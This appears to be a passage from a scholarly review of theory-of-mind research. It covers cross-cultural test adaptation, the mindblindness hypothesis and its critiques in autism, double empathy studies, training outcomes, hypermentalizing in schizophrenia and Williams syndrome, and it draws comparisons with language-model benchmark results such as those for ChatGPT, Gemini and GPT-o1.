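Researchers who take a theory-of-mind test to another country usually change its materials but not its correct answers. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* used a Chinese version of the scale that differs from the American one only in the names of the characters and objects. *Cultural variation in young children’s social motivation for peer collaboration* used nuts and sweets in the diverse-desires task and a toy cow in a fish tin in the false-belief task. *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children* replaced names with "the man" or "the girl" for Swedish signers, who would otherwise have had to spell each name letter by letter.

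Such changes remove task demands that have nothing to do with minds, so researchers can fairly compare when children acquire the concepts on the scale. That is how they found the different order in China and Iran. But the changes cannot reveal a concept that the scale leaves out, because Wellman and Liu chose the five steps and decided which answers count as correct.

The same is true of most multilingual tests for models. Tong and colleagues wrote their questions in Chinese, translated them into English by machine and had people check the translation. Most models scored almost the same in both languages, though most newer ones did slightly better in Chinese and older ones such as Llama 2 did slightly better in English. XToM, a 2025 benchmark by Chunkit Chan and colleagues, covers five languages, and models' scores differed more between them. A gap between languages may show that a model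 cannot apply what it has learned from English to another language. Equal scores in Chinese and English do not show that a model knows how Chinese people ordinarily explain behaviour. Tong and colleagues list the restriction to two languages and their cultures as a limitation.

To test another community's folk psychology (its everyday account of the mind), researchers would have to let members of that community write the questions and decide which answers are right. The right answers might then change. For example, when GPT-4 was given the story about Lisa's remark on the curtains, it often replied that the story did not specify what she knew. The researchers counted this as an error, but a Samoan adult who holds that other minds are opaque might consider it the right answer.

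A model may still be able to describe the doctrine accurately, because anthropologists have written about it in English. This would be the kind of knowledge about a folk psychology that a student gets from a textbook. To test whether a model can also use that folk psychology, researchers could ask Samoan adults what they would say aloud in everyday situations and what they would privately expect to happen, then have the model predict both answers. A model with only textbook knowledge might apply the doctrine to both and predict that Samoans have no expectations about each other.

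## Autism, explicit reasoning about minds, and the limits of training

Autism is a developmental condition that clinicians diagnose from both differences in social communication and restricted or repetitive behaviour and interests. Several of the tests researchers now give to language models come from the study of autism. The Sally–Anne task became famous because most of the autistic children who took it in 1985 failed, and Francesca Happé later wrote the Strange Stories to look for subtler difficulties in autistic people who pass. This research also raised the questions of whether someone can reach the right answer by an unusual route and whether practice on the tests changes anything else, both of which now come up about models.

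### The mindblindness hypothesis

In 1990 Simon Baron-Cohen used the word "mindblindness" for a difficulty in attributing mental states, which he thought was central to autism. As he and others came to state it, the hypothesis makes four claims:

1. Autistic people lack a theory of mind, or develop one late and incompletely.
2. This difficulty is specific to autism.
3. Every autistic person has it to some degree.
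4. It explains autistic people's difficulties with communication and social life.

The idea was appealing because a single cognitive difference might explain many social ones. A child who does not realise that people hold different beliefs would have trouble keeping a secret, spotting a lie or judging how much a listener already knows.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, based their prediction on a theory of metarepresentation, the ability to represent a representation, such as Sally's belief about her marble. They compared autistic children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome, a genetic condition that usually causes intellectual disability. If general learning difficulties were enough to make a child fail, the children with Down's syndrome should have failed too.

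Each child saw the story twice, and the second time the marble went into the experimenter's pocket, which added a third possible answer. In the table, verbal mental age is the age at which a typical child gets the same vocabulary score.

| Group | Children | Mean age | Mean verbal mental age | Passed both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 11 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months | 4 (20%) |
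| Down's syndrome | 14 | 10 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Typically developing | 27 | 4 years 5 months | Not measured | 23 (85%) |

All the children could say where the marble was and where it had been at the start. The 16 autistic children who failed pointed to its real location both times, so they were not guessing. They were also older than the other children and knew more words than the children with Down's syndrome.

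The odd result in the table is that 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, although their vocabulary was similar to that of typical children just under three, who usually fail this task. Later studies found that many people with intellectual disabilities do fail. Nurit Yirmiya and colleagues combined the research in 1998 and concluded that autistic people had more severe difficulty with these tasks but were not the only group to have it. The four autistic children who passed are also a problem for the hypothesis, under which every autistic person has the difficulty.

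### Autistic people who pass

To find what distinguishes those who pass, Happé in 1995 pooled results from 70 autistic people, 34 people with intellectual disabilities and 70 typically developing children, and estimated how the chance of passing two false-belief tasks rises with verbal mental age. Typically developing children had a 50% chance at a verbal mental age of four, while autistic participants did not reach 50% until nine years and two months. The low pass rate in 1985 fits this estimate, since that group's average verbal mental age was about five and a half.

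The gap has at least two possible explanations. Autistic children may work out in words what other children grasp more directly, and so need more language to pass the task. Or the task may require language skills that a vocabulary score doesn't measure, such as grammar, in which many autistic children are further behind than in vocabulary.

Results from Helen Tager-Flusberg and Robert Joseph in 2005 give some support to the idea of a verbal route. They followed autistic children for a year and found that understanding complement clauses after verbs of saying was the best predictor of later success on false-belief tasks. This fits de Villiers's proposal that children learn about false beliefs from sentences that report false statements. But she proposed it for typically developing children too, so the result does not show that the route is specific to autism.

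A verbal route might work when someone asks a question but fail when nobody does. In 2009 Atsushi Senju and colleagues tested this with 19 adults diagnosed with Asperger syndrome and 17 non-autistic adults. Both groups answered ordinary false-belief questions correctly. They then watched an adapted version of Southgate's film without being asked anything. The non-autistic adults tended to look towards the window where the woman's false belief would lead her to reach, but the autistic adults did not. Senju and colleagues concluded that the autistic adults could reason about false beliefs but did not do so spontaneously.

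This looking measure has proved hard to replicate. Tobias Schuwerk and colleagues did find the effect in non-autistic adults, but they did not test autistic adults. In a separate 2015 study, Schuwerk and two colleagues found that the difference between autistic and non-autistic participants disappeared once both groups had seen how the film ended. A difference that disappears after a single viewing is unlikely to reflect a fixed inability to follow beliefs.

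Psychologists call it *compensation* when an autistic person shows good social skills despite a continuing difficulty with theory of mind. In 2019, Lucy Livingston and colleagues measured it in 136 autistic adolescents. They divided those who did poorly on a theory-of-mind task into two groups, based on how many signs of autism they showed in a standard diagnostic session, in which an examiner talks and does activities with the young person. They called those who showed few signs "high compensators" and those who showed many "low compensators".

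The high compensators had higher IQs and better executive function, and they reported more anxiety. Among adolescents who did well on the theory-of-mind task, those with few signs did not differ in these ways from those with many. This pattern fits the idea that general reasoning can partly substitute for a theory of mind, perhaps while increasing anxiety. However, the method relies on the theory-of-mind task being accurate. An adolescent who understands people well but does badly on the task would also count as a high compensator.

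Many autistic adults have nearly the opposite combination. *Judging meaning* reports that they can do reasonably well on tests that involve some social reasoning while having substantial difficulties in face-to-face interaction. Group differences on most of its tests were fairly small. Scores on the social tests correlated with scores on tests of grammar and of drawing inferences from stories, so the paper does not attribute the differences to theory of mind in particular.

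### Failed replications and the role of language

The most thorough critique of the mindblindness hypothesis is Gernsbacher and Yergeau's *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (2019). They report that over 75% of Google Scholar's 500 top-ranked articles on theory of mind and autism state that autistic people lack a theory of mind without presenting new data. They also list many other groups who tend to fail false-belief tasks, including children who are blind or deaf, or who have language impairments, epilepsy or cerebral palsy.

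Later studies have failed to reproduce some of the best-known findings. In 1986 Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith asked children to put four pictures in order. In one set, a girl puts down her teddy bear to smell a flower, a boy takes the bear, and she turns round to find it gone. The autistic children did badly on sets like this but very well on sets about physical events, such as a rock rolling downhill. Four other teams used the same pictures and found no significant difference between autistic and non-autistic participants on the sets about people's intentions.

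The table shows the size of the group differences in standard deviations, with negative values meaning that autistic participants scored lower:

| Test | Original studies | Later replications combined | 99.9% confidence interval for the replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture sequences about intentions | −1.71 | −0.04 | −0.69 to 0.61 |
| Strange Stories | −1.70 | −0.23 | −0.48 to 0.02 |

Gernsbacher and Yergeau point out that both intervals include zero, but they chose a stricter interval than the 95% psychologists normally use. A 95% interval for the Strange Stories would exclude zero, running from about −0.38 to −0.08, so there is probably a small average difference. With a difference of −0.23, the average autistic participant would score higher than about 41% of non-autistic participants, and the two groups would overlap almost completely.

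Another 2019 review, by Tjasa Velikonja and colleagues, combined studies of adults and found a larger difference of about 1.1 standard deviations across theory-of-mind tests. The two reviews cover different tests and samples, and many of the tests are open to dispute, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how well autistic people understand others.

The critics' main alternative explanation for autistic people's lower scores on false-belief tests is difficulty with language. In one study they cite, understanding of spoken language accounted for nearly half of the variation in scores, and in others vocabulary predicted scores better than a diagnosis of autism did. Autism is defined partly by difficulty with communication, so a test made of spoken stories and questions may penalise autistic people for reasons unrelated to how well they understand beliefs.

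Defenders of the hypothesis that autistic people lack a theory of mind have suggested that those who pass the tests must "hack out" the answers using language. Gernsbacher and Yergeau find this implausible, asking why people with communication difficulties would rely on language more than people without them. Happé found, however, that the autistic people who pass tend to be those with the strongest language, so this objection isn't decisive. The suggestion still has a serious flaw, because no test result could count against the hypothesis if failing shows that someone lacks a theory of mind and passing shows only that they compensated for lacking one.

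The critics also cite 19 studies in which autistic people understood intentions, goals or desires. In one, autistic preschoolers recognised what another person was trying to do and helped. These results refute the idea that autistic people see others as mindless objects. They are less relevant to whether autistic people understand false beliefs, because children can understand what someone wants long before they understand that the person is mistaken.

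Difficulty with false-belief tasks is not unique to autism, and not every autistic person has it. Many autistic children pass these tasks later than their vocabulary would suggest, but it is uncertain how much of the delay comes from difficulty understanding minds and how much from difficulty with language. Even if autistic people have more difficulty with these tasks on average, that would not show that the difficulty causes their social problems, which also depend on how other people treat them.

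### The double empathy problem

In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, built a different account on this last point and called it the double empathy problem. *The social self* describes his view that understanding can break down between any two people, and is more likely to when their dispositions differ greatly. On this view, autistic people may misread non-autistic people, but non-autistic people also misread them, and researchers have mistaken a problem between two people for a defect in the autistic person.

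There is good evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people. In 2016 Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two triangles to act out a mental interaction, such as one triangle coaxing the other. Non-autistic viewers were worse at recognising the interaction when an autistic person had made the animation. *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* found the same with a new group of non-autistic adults in the UK.

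Baron-Cohen co-wrote *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person and the Effect of Disclosing the Diagnosis* (Rum, Genzer and colleagues, 2025), in which 99 non-autistic students watched an autistic adult tell a story from his or her own life and judged how the speaker felt. The researchers compared the students' judgements with the speaker's own report, whereas in most theory-of-mind tests the researcher who wrote the story decides the right answer.

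Milton's account also suggests that two autistic people should understand each other about as well as two non-autistic people do, and that mixed pairs should do worse. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 72 participants arranged in chains, in which each person retold a story to the next. Autistic chains preserved the story as well as non-autistic ones, while chains that alternated autistic and non-autistic people lost details faster.

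This became one of the best-known results in favour of double empathy, so the researchers repeated it with over four times as many people. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, tested 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The procedure was as follows:

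1. The first person in a chain of six watches a video of a man reading a short passage, then has a chance to practise retelling it.
2. The second person comes in and listens to the first retell it. The first person leaves, and the second retells it to the third.
3. This continues to the sixth person, who retells it alone. The researchers score how many of 30 details survive at each step.
4. The chain does the same with another passage. One passage is fiction and the other factual.

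This time mixed chains lost no more than the others. For the fictional story, the data were about eight times as likely under a model that ignored the type of chain as under one that included it. For the factual passage, they were 125 times as likely. This is evidence of little or no difference, not just a failure to detect one.

The analysis found one unpredicted difference. Autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic chains did (p = 0.042). In the fitted model, non-autistic chains lost about 9.5 details between the first person and the sixth, and autistic chains lost about 12.5. The difference only just reached significance and did not appear with the factual passage, so it may be due to chance.

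Participants also rated their rapport with each partner on a scale up to 500. Storytellers gave ratings about 33 points higher in non-autistic chains than in autistic ones, and about 36 points higher than in mixed ones. Autistic chains had no clear advantage in rapport over mixed chains, although *Social motor synchrony and interactive rapport in autistic, non-autistic, and mixed-neurotype dyads* cites earlier studies in which pairs of the same neurotype got on better. Telling people in advance whether their partners were autistic raised rapport somewhat.

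Crompton and colleagues suggest that the larger sample was more varied in age, gender, ethnicity and IQ, and that these differences between partners may have mattered more than autism did. They add that some autistic participants may have been masking (hiding autistic traits to fit in). The task itself may also explain the result. Someone retelling a memorised passage does not have to work out what the listener thinks, and the listener does not have to interpret a hint or a joke, so the misunderstandings Milton describes would have little chance to arise.

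The null result counts against the prediction about mixed pairs, at least for this kind of exchange. It doesn't support the mindblindness hypothesis either, because the autistic participants passed information on about as well as the non-autistic ones. However, the participants all communicated in speech and had high average IQs, so the study cannot show how autistic people with intellectual disabilities would have done.

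Studies of free conversation find differences in style that a partner could easily misinterpret. *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts* found that pairs of autistic speakers left longer pauses between turns, and argues against treating such differences as signs of difficulty. *Communication in Autistic Adults* describes evidence that non-autistic pairs had better rapport when they looked at each other more and gave more small signals of attention, such as "mm-hm", while autistic pairs had better rapport when they did less of both. A non-autistic listener could therefore mistake an autistic partner's silence and averted gaze for boredom when the partner is enjoying the conversation.

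### What training changed

If autistic people's social difficulties come from a poor theory of mind, teaching them to understand mental states should make social life easier. Sally Ozonoff and Judith Miller tried this in 1995 with nine autistic adolescent boys with IQs in the normal range. Five of them had four and a half months of training in conversational skills and in how to infer what others think, while the other four had no training. The trained boys improved on several false-belief tasks, but their parents and teachers saw no change in their general social competence.

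Julie Hadwin and colleagues taught 30 autistic children aged 4 to 13 about emotions, beliefs or pretence. Each child studied one topic for about half an hour a day for eight days. In 1996, the researchers reported that children could learn to pass tasks on mental states, including new examples of the kind they had practised, and that the improvement lasted. But children did not improve on the topics they had not been taught. The researchers suggested that the children might have learned rules for passing the tasks without understanding the concepts behind them.

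In 1997 the same researchers reported on recordings of the children talking about a picture book before and after the teaching. The children had become no better at developing the conversation, and they used words for mental states no more often. A child could thus learn that Sally will look in the basket without talking any more about what the characters in a book were thinking.

These were small studies, and later trials used random assignment. Sander Begeer and colleagues (2011) assigned 40 autistic children aged 8 to 13 to a 16-week course or a waiting list. The children on the course improved in their conceptual understanding of theory of mind, but not in their more elementary understanding, their self-reported empathy or their social behaviour as rated by their parents. The parents reported no progress even though they knew which children had taken the course, and knowing this would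 normally make parents more likely to report progress. With 40 children, however, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

In a 2014 systematic review for Cochrane, Sue Fletcher-Watson and colleagues examined 22 randomised trials with 695 participants. The trials tested training in theory of mind and in skills thought to lead to it, such as joint attention and recognising emotions. The reviewers found some evidence that people can learn these skills, but little evidence that they keep them, use them in other settings or develop related abilities. They rated the quality of the evidence low or very low. The trials were small, averaging about 32 people, and used many different outcome measures.

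Henry Wellman and colleagues had more encouraging results in 2002, when they used cut-out thought bubbles to teach autistic children to think of a belief as a picture in a person's head. Several children then passed false-belief tasks, and some also improved on tasks they had not practised. The paper's title calls what they acquired "an alternative to a theory of mind", which assumes that learning about beliefs from pictures taught them something different from what typical children learn through conversation. The results alone do not establish this, since a child who uses thought bubbles to predict what people do in new situations has much of what psychologists mean by a theory of mind.

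Poor transfer to daily life has several possible explanations. The children may have learned only how to answer the questions. They may have understood beliefs better but been unable to use that understanding quickly enough in real conversation. Or their social difficulties may have had other causes. On Milton's account, teaching only the autistic child addresses only half of the problem, because it does not help the classmates who misunderstand her to understand her better.

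### Where the comparison with models fits

Two parts of this research have reasonable parallels in language models. A model tested on stories reaches its answers through language, as some autistic people are thought to do when they pass false-belief tasks. Training on theory-of-mind questions can improve a model's answers to similar questions without improving its answers to different ones.

In 2025, Sneheel Sarangi and Hanan Salam trained small language models by rewarding correct answers on existing sets of theory-of-mind questions, then tested the models on sets held back from training. The models improved on questions like the ones in training but not on questions with a different structure. With longer training, scores on the familiar sets kept rising while scores on some unfamiliar ones stayed the same or fell. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the models had learned statistical patterns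 in the training sets instead of a general ability.

Small models may not be representative, and the evidence is mixed even for them. Yi-Long Lu and colleagues found in the same year that ordinary fine-tuning on example answers led to improvements that carried over to other theory-of-mind benchmarks. But benchmarks often share a format, so moving between them is a much smaller change than moving from a false-belief task to a conversation.

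The resemblance is useful mainly as a warning about method. Hadwin's team tested new examples of the taught concept, concepts they had not taught, and ordinary conversation. A developer who trains a model on belief questions could similarly test it on new belief stories, stories about desires or emotions, and real tasks, such as explaining a change of plan to a colleague who missed the meeting. A high score on the new belief stories would be little evidence that the model can do the real tasks.

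Compensation is harder to apply to models. Livingston's method looks for people who do poorly on a theory of mind task but show good social behaviour, and it attributes the good behaviour to other abilities. The nearest equivalent is a model that fails when it answers immediately but succeeds when it reasons in writing, as Ackerman found for keeping track of knowledge. But written reasoning may just give the model more steps in which to do the same thing. To call it compensation, researchers would need evidence that the model solves the problem differently when it writes.

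The idea of a verbal route has a similar problem when applied to language models. It is informative about people because they might have solved the task without language, and psychologists can test for this with silent films or pictures. A model that has processed only text has no other route, so calling its success "merely verbal" does not distinguish it from any other kind of success.

### ChatGPT tested alongside autistic adults

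Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, gave the same two tests to 51 autistic people without intellectual disabilities, groups of 54 non-autistic people, and the early 2024 versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test was an Italian version of the Strange Stories with 13 stories, and the other had 58 short scenes about emotions.

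The autistic participants scored lower than the non-autistic ones on both tests. On the 13 stories, GPT-3.5 got 11 right and GPT-4 got all of them, which was significantly better than the autistic group. On the emotion scenes, GPT-3.5 scored 53% and GPT-4 scored 66%. GPT-3.5's score was significantly lower than that of non-autistic people but not significantly different from that of autistic people. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT's accuracy was halfway between the two groups, and that its style of answering resembled that of autistic people.

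The scores do not support this conclusion well. GPT-4's perfect score on the stories cannot be halfway between two groups of people who made mistakes. On the emotion scenes, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from either group, so there is no reason to place it nearer to one of them. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the autistic group, but this is weak evidence that they are alike, because they could have made different errors, or the same errors for different reasons.

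GPT-3.5's two failures on the stories show how misleading the comparison can be. In one story, a woman tries to persuade a boy to take a kitten by saying she will drown her kittens if nobody takes them. The other is a double bluff, in which a known liar's brother has to decide whether to believe him. These were also the two hardest stories for the autistic participants, but more than half of those participants got each one right (47% failed the first and 39% failed the second).

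Attanasio and colleagues compared the style of the answers using conversational principles described by the philosopher Paul Grice, such as saying enough but not too much and keeping to the point. They judged that ChatGPT broke these principles in ways that resemble some autistic people's answers. GPT-3.5's reply about the kittens runs to more than 100 words and includes advice on neutering cats. The autistic answers they quote are a single sentence or less, including "because she cannot keep kitten". Some of these answers are vague or off the point, but they are not long and instructional like GPT-3.5's reply.

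A simpler explanation for ChatGPT's style is its training. People who rate a chatbot's answers may reward thoroughness and caution, which would produce long, noncommittal replies like GPT-4's answers about the faux pas. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison of style was qualitative and needs more systematic work. They also gave ChatGPT an extra instruction to be precise about emotions, and both versions they tested are now old.

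### Why likening autistic people to machines is wrong

Attanasio and colleagues meant their study to help autistic people, and suggest that ChatGPT might one day help them interpret social situations. But the comparison between autistic people and machines has a longer history. Gernsbacher and Yergeau quote a claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind "together with robots and chimpanzees". They also quote Alison Gopnik imagining that, to an autistic person, other people look like noisy bags of skin that move for no apparent reason.

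This is false as a description of autistic people. They have beliefs, desires and feelings, form friendships, and often want company that other people deny them. Nobody has shown that a language model has any of these. An autistic person who misreads a colleague's remark may worry about it all evening, and an adolescent who hides her difficulties may become anxious from the effort. A model's similar score on 13 stories is no evidence that it has experiences like these.

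Language models and autistic people also come to pass or fail theory-of-mind tests in different ways. A language model is fluent, but text may be its only source of information about people. Many autistic children are late to speak, and some never do, but they live among people whose behaviour they can watch. Autistic people also vary greatly, so comparing their average score with a chatbot's sets many different people against a single system.

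A doctor or judge who believes that autistic people cannot understand minds, including their own, has a reason to discount what an autistic person says about her wishes or experiences. Gernsbacher and Yergeau argue that the claim undermines autistic people's autonomy and credibility in this way, and they note that psychologists have made it in American court cases. Likening autistic people to machines makes this harm worse, because most people think that machines have no wishes to respect.

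Language models could also spread the claim. The count of the 500 articles suggests that researchers state it far more often than they test it, and models learn from that writing. A chatbot advising a teacher about an autistic pupil might repeat the claim as settled fact.

This research would be better used to test how well models understand autistic people. Researchers could adapt Rum and colleagues' method by giving a model written accounts by autistic and non-autistic people and asking what each writer felt or meant. The writers would then decide which answers are right. If the model did worse with the autistic writers, it would have the same difficulty as the non-autistic viewers of Edey's triangles.

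## Excessive and uneven attribution in schizophrenia and Williams syndrome

Suppose one of Edey's participants animates one triangle coaxing another out of a corner. One viewer sees two shapes drifting at random, while another sees the first triangle luring the second into a trap. The first viewer has attributed too little to the triangles and the second too much, but most of the tests described so far would give both viewers the same score. Researchers who study schizophrenia have to distinguish these errors, because some people with the condition see hostile intentions where there are none.

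### Three kinds of wrong answer

*Introducing MASC* (Dziobek, Fleck and colleagues, 2006) presented a test that makes this possible, the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC). Participants watch a 15-minute film about four people who meet for dinner. The film stops 45 times for a question about what a character thinks, feels or intends. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. The test was first given to 19 adults with Asperger syndrome and 20 others.

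Researchers need a licence to use the real questions, so this example is invented. A host is showing his guests holiday photographs. Lena glances at the clock and says, "Goodness, you took a lot!" Why does she say this?

| Answer | How it counts |
|---|---|
| She is bored and hopes he will stop soon | Correct |
| She is impressed that he took so many | Undermentalizing: the mental state is too simple |
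| There are several hundred photographs | No mentalizing: the answer gives a fact instead of a mental state |
| She envies his holiday and wants to humiliate him in front of the others | Hypermentalizing: the mental state is more elaborate than the evidence warrants |

Hypermentalizing, also called overmentalizing, is common in people without any diagnosis. Refoua, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *The next frontier in mindreading?*, calculated from another researcher's data on 1,230 American students that 47% of their errors were hypermentalizing, 35% undermentalizing and 18% no mentalizing. A few hypermentalizing errors are therefore not a symptom. According to *Hypermentalizing*, clinicians see it most clearly when someone gives long, detailed accounts of other people's minds that have little to do with reality and is certain they are true.

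### Persecutory delusions as misread intentions

Schizophrenia can involve positive symptoms, such as delusions and hallucinations, and negative symptoms, such as speaking little or losing motivation. In his 1992 book *The Cognitive Neuropsychology of Schizophrenia*, Chris Frith explained persecutory delusions as mistakes about other people's intentions. His account runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people who develop schizophrenia learned as children that others have beliefs and intentions, and have relied on this for years.
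2. When they become ill, they get worse at working out what those intentions are.
3. They still expect to find intentions behind what people do, so they continue to infer them, often wrongly.
4. If two colleagues stop talking when she enters the room, a woman may conclude that they were talking about her, and then that they are plotting against her.

The woman has a theory of mind and uses it, which distinguishes schizophrenia from autism as Frith and others then understood it. Frith expected that people with mainly negative symptoms would instead have difficulty representing mental states at all.

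People with schizophrenia have trouble with theory-of-mind tests. Mirjam Sprong and colleagues combined 29 studies in 2007 and found that the average person with the diagnosis scored about 1.25 standard deviations lower than the average person without it, and lower than about 90% of people without it. People in remission also scored lower, though by less, so the difficulty is not limited to people with active delusions.

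However, the average gap is weak evidence for Frith's account of persecution. Jáni, Gajdoš and colleagues (2022) point out in *Successful mentalizing in schizophrenia* that most tests do not distinguish attributing too much from attributing too little, so a low score could reflect either.

Tests that do distinguish them partly support Frith. *Theory of mind in women with borderline personality disorder or schizophrenia* cites earlier studies that found an association between hypermentalizing errors and positive symptoms. In 2011, Christiane Montag and colleagues gave the MASC to 80 people with paranoid schizophrenia. Delusions were associated with hypermentalizing, and negative symptoms with failing to consider mental states, much as Frith would expect.

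*Impaired Recognition of Communicative Interactions from Biological Motion in Schizophrenia* reports a similar bias with films in which moving points of light represent two people. Participants judged whether the two were communicating. Those with schizophrenia did worse, mainly because they saw communication where there was none. Some thought the figures might be talking or making facial expressions, although the points of light could not show either.

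Other results don't fit the pattern of excessive attribution. *Preserved implicit mentalizing in schizophrenia despite poor explicit performance* used films of two triangles that move at random, pursue simple goals or seem to influence each other's thoughts. People with schizophrenia described the last two kinds less accurately than the comparison group and mentioned fewer intentions. They did not attribute more intentions to any of the films, including the random ones, or see more connection between the triangles' movements. In contrast, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues found in 2003 that people with persecutory delusions saw connections that did not exist. *Two Sides of Theory of Mind* found that what people with paranoid schizophrenia attributed to moving shapes was unrelated to the severity of their positive symptoms.

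The materials may explain part of this disagreement, since a human figure suggests more possible intentions than a triangle does. Delusions of persecution are also about threats to oneself, and nobody in these films threatens the viewer. A person could misread her own neighbours and still describe strangers at a dinner party accurately. Even where hypermentalizing and delusions occur together, the delusion may come first, because someone convinced of a plot has a reason to look for hidden motives everywhere. The evidence therefore supports a link between positive symptoms and hypermentalizing on some tests, but not the claim that misreading intentions causes delusions.

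### Williams syndrome and the two components

Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition that usually causes mild to moderate intellectual disability. Many people with it are unusually sociable, speak fluently and are good at recognizing faces. If social interest and fluent language were enough to produce a theory of mind, people with Williams syndrome should have a good one.

In *Is there a social module?* (1995), Annette Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues tested people with Williams syndrome on language, faces and theory of mind. Most passed the theory-of-mind tasks, and the researchers described theory of mind as an "islet of relatively preserved ability". The result appealed to supporters of the modular account, since a specialised mechanism could develop normally even when general intelligence does not.

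But the participants were between 9 and 23 years old, and the tasks were standard ones for much younger children. The study also lacked a well-matched comparison group without autism. Participants with an intellectual disability of any cause might have passed such tasks, and fluent speech might have helped them because the tasks consisted largely of stories and questions.

In *A componential view of theory of mind*, Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan (2000) proposed that theory of mind has two components. The social-perceptual component covers judging what people feel or intend from their faces, voices and movements. The social-cognitive component covers reasoning about mental states, such as working out that Sally, who didn't see her marble being moved, still thinks it is in the basket. They argued that Williams syndrome spares the social-perceptual component but not the social-cognitive one.

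To test the second, they compared children with Williams syndrome to children with Prader–Willi syndrome, another genetic condition, and children with intellectual disabilities of no specific type. *Social Phenotypes of Autism Spectrum Disorders and Williams Syndrome* reports that they matched the groups for age, IQ and language. The children with Williams syndrome showed no advantage in false-belief reasoning. *Second-Order Belief Attribution in Williams Syndrome* (Sullivan and Tager-Flusberg, 1999) had also found no significant difference between such groups in reasoning about beliefs about beliefs.

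The evidence for a spared perceptual component is more modest. In 1998, Tager-Flusberg and colleagues asked adults to judge mental states from photographs of eyes. Adults with Williams syndrome did better than those with Prader–Willi syndrome, but only about half of the Williams syndrome group did as well as typical adults.

Porter, Coltheart and Langdon (2008), in *Theory of Mind in Williams Syndrome Assessed Using a Nonverbal Task*, had participants arrange pictures into stories so that they could not rely on speech. The Williams group had a specific difficulty with false belief, but it came from only one subgroup. Hsu and Rao (2023), in *Computerized False Belief Tasks Impact Mentalizing Ability in People with Williams Syndrome*, found that participants understood false belief better when shown animations instead of still pictures, so some earlier failures may reflect the demands of the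 task. *Pragmatic skills in people with Williams syndrome* describes the evidence as contradictory but concludes that any difficulties have more to do with reasoning about minds than with perceiving emotion.

Karmiloff-Smith, Brown and colleagues (2003) later warned in *Dethroning the Myth* against treating Williams syndrome as a normal mind with some parts missing. They argue that a brain that has developed differently from the start is unlikely to contain intact modules alongside damaged ones. Inferring separate modules from a dissociation between abilities therefore works less well here than for adults who have had strokes, where it is reasonably reliable. A person with Williams syndrome might, for example, recognise faces well through unusual mental processes.

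Still, a child can talk fluently and be very interested in people without reasoning unusually well about what they believe. This is a reason not to infer belief reasoning from a friendly and fluent manner, in a person or in a chatbot. It does not show that children cannot learn about beliefs from language, because intellectual disability may limit what children with Williams syndrome learn from conversation.

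### Counting a model's errors by direction

Applying these distinctions to language models means comparing patterns of error. A model whose answers attribute too much meaning to a gesture does not have schizophrenia, and its errors are no reason to think that people with schizophrenia resemble machines.

Two models can each answer 80% of questions correctly but make opposite errors. One might classify harmless remarks as insults, while the other fails to detect real insults. An employer who used the first model to review complaints between colleagues would accuse innocent people, and one who used the second would overlook bullying.

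Research on language models has already found errors of attributing too much and too little. A model attributes too much when it ascribes a false belief to someone who watched the object move and so was not mistaken. GPT-4 attributed too little when it tended not to state what Lisa knew about the curtains.

Researchers usually classify models' errors by what went wrong in the reasoning. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, lists five types: shallow reasoning, failures of common sense, invented information, confusion about time and false causal links. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes how a model might mistake a simple exchange of information for a negotiation, and so misread what both people want. Such categories can help developers find a fault, but they don't show whether a model generally attributes too much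 or too little.

Refoua and colleagues used the MASC, so they could count errors of excessive and insufficient mental state attribution separately. They gave the film, with sound, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro six times. The model scored between 36 and 40 out of 45, while the 1,230 students averaged about 33.

| Error | Students, average per person | Gemini, average per run |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermentalizing | 5.7 | 2.7 |
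| Undermentalizing | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| No mentalizing | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Gemini made fewer errors of every kind than the students, and the gap was largest for hypermentalizing. The mix of errors did not differ significantly from the students' (p = 0.31), but the study had little chance of detecting a difference because Gemini made only 39 errors in total. Many of these were probably the same error repeated, since its answers were very similar from run to run. Another limitation is that the model dates from 2024.

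### Meaning in meaningless gestures

A good test of over-attribution needs questions where the right answer is that nothing in particular is going on. In *Mind the Motions*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025) included such questions in a test of body language. They cut four-second clips from sitcoms, films and reality shows and used a published dictionary of body language to label what each gesture meant in context. They labelled a gesture "invalid" if it was easy to see but did not point to any particular mental state. Models saw frames from the clip with the surrounding dialogue and chose among four explanations of the gesture.

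| Who answered | Correct on meaningful gestures | Correct on meaningless gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 76% | 86% |
| Non-experts | 63% | 73% |
| GPT-o1 | 65% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 66% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57% | 0% |

People did better on the meaningless gestures, whereas these models did better on the meaningful ones. GPT-o1 scored slightly higher than non-experts on meaningful gestures. Its problem was almost entirely seeing meaning where there was none, although its total of 62.5%, against 69.3% for non-experts, makes it look a little worse at everything. In one clip, it interpreted a person just sitting forward as showing empathy. The smallest model never recognised a gesture as meaningless, but this lowered its total only moderately because about five in six gestures had a meaning.

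The instructions may have contributed to this, because asking models to infer the most likely state of mind behind a gesture implies that there is one. The right answers also depend on a single dictionary and on annotators' judgement of when a gesture means nothing, which other viewers could dispute. All of these models are now old, so the study is more useful for its method than as evidence of how current models behave.

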